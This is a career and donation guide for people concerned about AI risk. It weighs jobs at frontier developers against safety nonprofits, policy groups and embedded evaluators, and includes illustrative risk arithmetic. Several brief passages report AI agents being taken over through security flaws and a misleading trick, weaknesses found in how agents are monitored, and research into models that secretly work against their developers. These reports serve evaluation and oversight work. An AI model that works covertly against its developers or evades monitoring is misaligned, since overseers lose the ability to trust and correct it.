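The effect of donating or taking a job depends on the specific recipient or role. The same developer may offer one job that reduces the risk of catastrophe and another that increases it. A donation of $10,000 makes no difference to a developer but can pay for about a month of research at a nonprofit.

### Jobs at a frontier developer

80,000 Hours suggests avoiding work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards very powerful AI. The table lists jobs at an AI developer, roughly from those that speed up progress the most to those that speed it up the least.

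| Job | How it speeds up AI | How it can reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training | Produces larger models, which 80,000 Hours thinks speeds progress most | Hardly at all |
| Model design, data and computing infrastructure | Gets more capability from each dollar | Hardly at all |
| Later training and applications | Makes models more useful, which attracts money for the next one | Somewhat, if the training targets faults such as deception |
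| Sales, fundraising, marketing and personnel | Brings in money and staff | Only if the company's success makes the world safer |
| Safety research | Can improve products, as RLHF did | Directly |
| Policy and governance | Very little | Through better rules, though the company is then helping to write rules for itself |
| Security | Very little | Keeps models away from thieves |

80,000 Hours last revised this advice in August 2024, and the third row probably now belongs higher. Judging by OpenAI's perplexity figures, training after pretraining produced almost three years of the company's progress, so a reinforcement learning job may speed up AI as much as a pretraining job.

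The employer matters more for some jobs than for others. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft helps however responsible the company is, while a communications job does good only if the company deserves to succeed. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies that encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles, so it advises people to notice when their work no longer has the effect they wanted.

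### Eleven experts and a flat refusal

80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances AI capabilities, and 11 replied, all anonymously. Roughly four were against it in most cases, four thought such jobs were often worth taking, and three thought it depended on the project or the person. Almost all attached conditions.

One opponent argued that some safety problems take years to solve however many people work on them. For example, a problem might take 20 years to solve without AGI and 10 years with it. If humanity has only five years after AGI arrives before someone causes a disaster, researchers can do half the work in that time, but they need ten years beforehand for the other half. Another opponent objected most to publishing capabilities advances and to making AI companies look profitable, because both draw more people into the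 field.

An expert on the other side thought an engineer's small effect on capabilities was easy to outweigh with skills, connections and influence. Another thought a capabilities job at a leading developer was acceptable if the employee could improve trust between developers. This expert's suggested threshold was a 1% reduction, achieved without deception, in one developer's estimate of the chance that another would betray it after building transformative AI first. A 0.1% reduction might be too small. Nobody can measure such small changes in trust, and the expert advised people who can't judge their own effect to stay out of capabilities research.

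Experts on both sides warned that colleagues can change a person's mind for bad reasons. One imagined someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends there and ends up believing that the risk is overblown, without hearing a good argument for this. Another favoured spending part of a career at developers and part outside them. The experts answered before mid-2023, when the field was much smaller, so one engineer now makes less difference to the field's speed. There is also probably less time left to use skills learned at a developer.

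One critic advises every software engineer who asks against joining a frontier developer, even to work on safety. In the critic's view, companies use most safety research to improve products or to justify further scaling. Someone who joins to be able to warn outsiders may never become senior enough to see the important secrets. They can also probably give such a warning only once, so they may wait too long for convincing evidence.

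The critic adds that anyone able to get a research job at a frontier developer can already do good research elsewhere. This is a strong objection to joining just to learn. The claim about safety research goes too far, because some of that research gives outsiders evidence they couldn't otherwise get, as Korbak's help with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did. But the company decides how to use most of its safety team's results, so an applicant has to trust its management more than a nonprofit researcher does.

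### Choosing an organisation

| Organisation | Access to frontier models | Independence | Need for donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Full | Judges its own work | None |
| Safety nonprofit | Whatever developers allow | Weaker if it relies on their goodwill | Often high |
| Government institute | Early access, mostly through voluntary agreements | Free of company money, but subject to politics | Low; it needs staff more |
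| Advocacy group | Very little | High, unless AI companies or their staff fund it | Highest for groups that big funders avoid |

Government institutes can do useful work with voluntary access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the center's staff could take over the agent's session about half the time by combining these flaws with a trick that misled the agent. But OpenAI chose which examples to publish, and either side can end a voluntary agreement.

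Nonprofits also depend on the companies they examine. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it free access to their models. METR (2026) disclosed that when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. Donations don't remove this dependence, but a nonprofit with secure funding can more easily refuse bad terms.

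### Policy or technical research

Michael Dickens, a private donor, planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50% and wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. He doesn't expect a pause campaign to succeed, but thinks every other plan is worse. He chose PauseAI US because it organises protests and letters to Congress, and because no grantmaker supports it.

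In a rough model from the year before, Dickens estimated that a dollar for policy did about three times as much good as a dollar for technical research. In the same model, a dollar for research does more good if there is close to an even chance that researchers will solve alignment without government help. He admits that he chose policy before he built the model and would have changed the model if it had given a different answer. So the model is useful for identifying the assumption behind his choice, but it isn't independent evidence that the choice was right.

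His evidence on protests is also indirect. He found good studies suggesting that peaceful protests work, but those studies covered nationwide movements, and PauseAI's protests have been small. A lack of funding is a good reason to look at a group, though grantmakers sometimes avoid a group because they expect it to achieve little.

Carlsmith, who spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, gives the main reason to fund technical research as well. Most plans for a pause are meant to give researchers time to learn how to make advanced AI safe, so a pause achieves little if nobody does that research. He also supports restraint, but he wouldn't count on a pause long enough to make technical progress unnecessary. FAR.AI's funders have put money into this kind of work.

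Donors should therefore lean towards research if they think researchers could succeed in the time available, and towards policy if they think a solution is decades away, because only a long delay would then give the research time to succeed.

### Terms for donors

A donor can pay a large grant in instalments and write down beforehand what would justify the next one. Suppose a nonprofit asks for $300,000 over three years, and there is a 30% chance that the project will have clearly failed by the end of the first year. Paying in equal yearly instalments, and stopping if the project has failed, would save an average of $60,000 compared with paying everything at once. But the nonprofit then can't safely promise its staff three years of work, which may put off good applicants.

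Before restricting a grant to one project, a donor can ask to see the organisation's budget with and without the grant, to check that the organisation would not have paid for the project anyway. If the grant is unrestricted, the agreement can name events that would stop further payments, such as the nonprofit becoming a for-profit company or starting to train frontier models.

Governance rights are useful only if the donor can enforce them. DeepMind's founders could not enforce Google's promise of an ethics board. A right to see unpublished results or to stop paying is more modest but easier to use.

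Someone giving $10,000 can rarely negotiate any of this, but can choose groups that publish their results and failures, and look for matching offers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match up to $1.3 million in gifts to MIRI in 2025, and up to $900,000 in gifts to Palisade Research, which shows policymakers how AI systems can hack. A match makes a gift more valuable only if the fund would otherwise have kept the money or spent it less well.

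### Terms for employees

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company on what he could say in public. Anthropic must approve what he writes specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He tells the company's communications staff what he is planning. He says that being unable to write as he wants would be a strong reason to leave.

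He also planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably resign or see Anthropic's shares fall in value. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice and suggests keeping friends outside the company, so that not everyone an employee talks to depends on its success.

Carlsmith published his doubts before he started, which makes it harder for him to forget them and easier for others to hold him to them. But his conditions for leaving are general, apart from the one on writing. He will leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake or that he could do better work elsewhere, and the people and incentives around him could influence both judgements. A condition that someone else can check is safer. For example, a safety researcher could pledge in writing to resign if the company releases a model that exceeded a published danger limit in the company's own tests, and give a copy to a friend who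 works elsewhere.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access close to an employee's, but answers to an outside organisation. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators. By December, both had started to act on those promises, but on very different terms.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's first pilots |
|---|---|---|
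| People and time | Six METR employees | Apollo Research: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data or model architecture | Selected models, records and staff; no access to Slack, the internal messaging system |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions from Apollo; Transluce can't publish results on internal models |

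Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's terms and adds that METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom so far. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work. He welcomes the four projects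 but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the company's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

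OpenAI has therefore not yet matched Anthropic, although Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators.

Even brief access can expose faults. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its agents and found several new weaknesses. But short visits can't show that a company has no other problems. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR's investigators spent only six days on site for their report on the Hugging Face attack and left much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

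### A donor with $10,000

The four-part accounting can show which assumptions decide a particular choice. As in the example at the start, a lost month adds 300 units of risk and a year of safety research removes 2. All the inputs except Anthropic's headcount are invented.

| Choice | S | T | L | B | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to a safety nonprofit | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.14 |
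| $10,000 to a policy campaign | 0 | −0.045 | 0 | 0 | −0.045 |
| Five years in pretraining | 0 | 2.7 | −0.85 | 0 | +1.85 |
| One year of safety research at a developer | 4 | 2 | 0 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| One year of safety research at a nonprofit | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.75 |

The grant in the opening example paid four researchers for a year and reduced the risk by 7 units. If each researcher costs $125,000, a $10,000 donation pays for a fiftieth of that work and reduces the risk by 0.14 units.

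The donor could instead support a $10 million campaign with a 5% chance of winning a law that delays dangerous AI by three months. The law would remove 900 units, so the campaign removes 45 on average, and the donor's share, a thousandth of the funding, removes 0.045. The nonprofit is the better choice unless the campaign has more than about a 16% chance of success. If the law would delay dangerous AI by a year, the campaign is the better choice above about a 4% chance.

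The answer can also reverse depending on how much risk a lost month adds. If a lost month adds 1,200 units, the figure that made the opening grant harmful, the gift to the nonprofit adds 0.04 units of risk and the gift to the campaign removes 0.18. Donors who think a lost month adds this much risk therefore have two reasons to prefer policy.

The timing rule favours making either gift now if the donor expects much more money to reach the same group next year.

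### An engineer offered a pretraining job

Suppose the engineer is ten times as productive as an average worker, and half of their work would have happened anyway. By the earlier estimate, five years in the job brings dangerous capabilities forward by 6.6 hours, so T is 2.7.

The job might still reduce the risk if the employer is unusually careful. By the same formula, the engineer moves a company of Anthropic's size (5,300 staff) ahead by about 12 hours. If each month gained adds five percentage points to the company's chance of leading the field, the engineer adds about 0.085 points. If this company leading instead of its nearest rival removes 1,000 units of risk, L is −0.85. The job then adds 1.85 units of risk, so the engineer should turn it down.

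The answer changes if the company's lead removes more than about 3,200 units of risk, which is as much as nearly eleven months of extra preparation would remove. An engineer who believes the lead removes that much should check the belief against what the company has given up for safety, since most people with a job offer have reasons to think well of the employer. If the lead removes 5,000 units, taking the job reduces the risk by about 1.5 units, but this benefit disappears if rivals respond by bringing dangerous AI forward by another four hours.

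These figures compare the job with leaving AI altogether. If the engineer could do average safety research at a nonprofit for the same five years, that would remove 8.75 units. The pretraining job would then be better only if the company's lead were worth nearly four years of preparation.

### A safety researcher with two offers

In the table, the developer's models, compute and colleagues make the researcher twice as productive, so S is 4 a year instead of 2. The developer also applies more of the results to its products, which raises T from 0.75 to 2. Other companies are less likely to adopt a rival's methods than a nonprofit's, so B is only −0.2. The overall result is slightly better for the developer, at −2.2 compared with −1.75.

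The nonprofit is the better choice for the researcher if working at the developer would make them less than about 1.8 times as productive. To help estimate this, they can ask before accepting how much compute the safety team received last year, whether the company has blocked any of the team's papers, and which of the team's findings changed a release.

Who would otherwise fill each job can also change the answer. Suppose the developer's next candidate would have done everything half as well as the researcher, while the nonprofit's post would have stayed vacant. Joining the developer then removes only 1.1 units, and the nonprofit is better. But if the displaced candidate takes the nonprofit job and does that half as well too, choosing the developer removes almost 2 units in total and is again better. The researcher can ask both organisations whom they would hire instead.

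Better access for outsiders would strengthen the case for the nonprofit job. If it made a nonprofit researcher 50% more productive, with the same side effects, the job would remove 2.75 units a year. METR's six employees at Anthropic may already benefit this much, but few other nonprofit researchers have comparable access.
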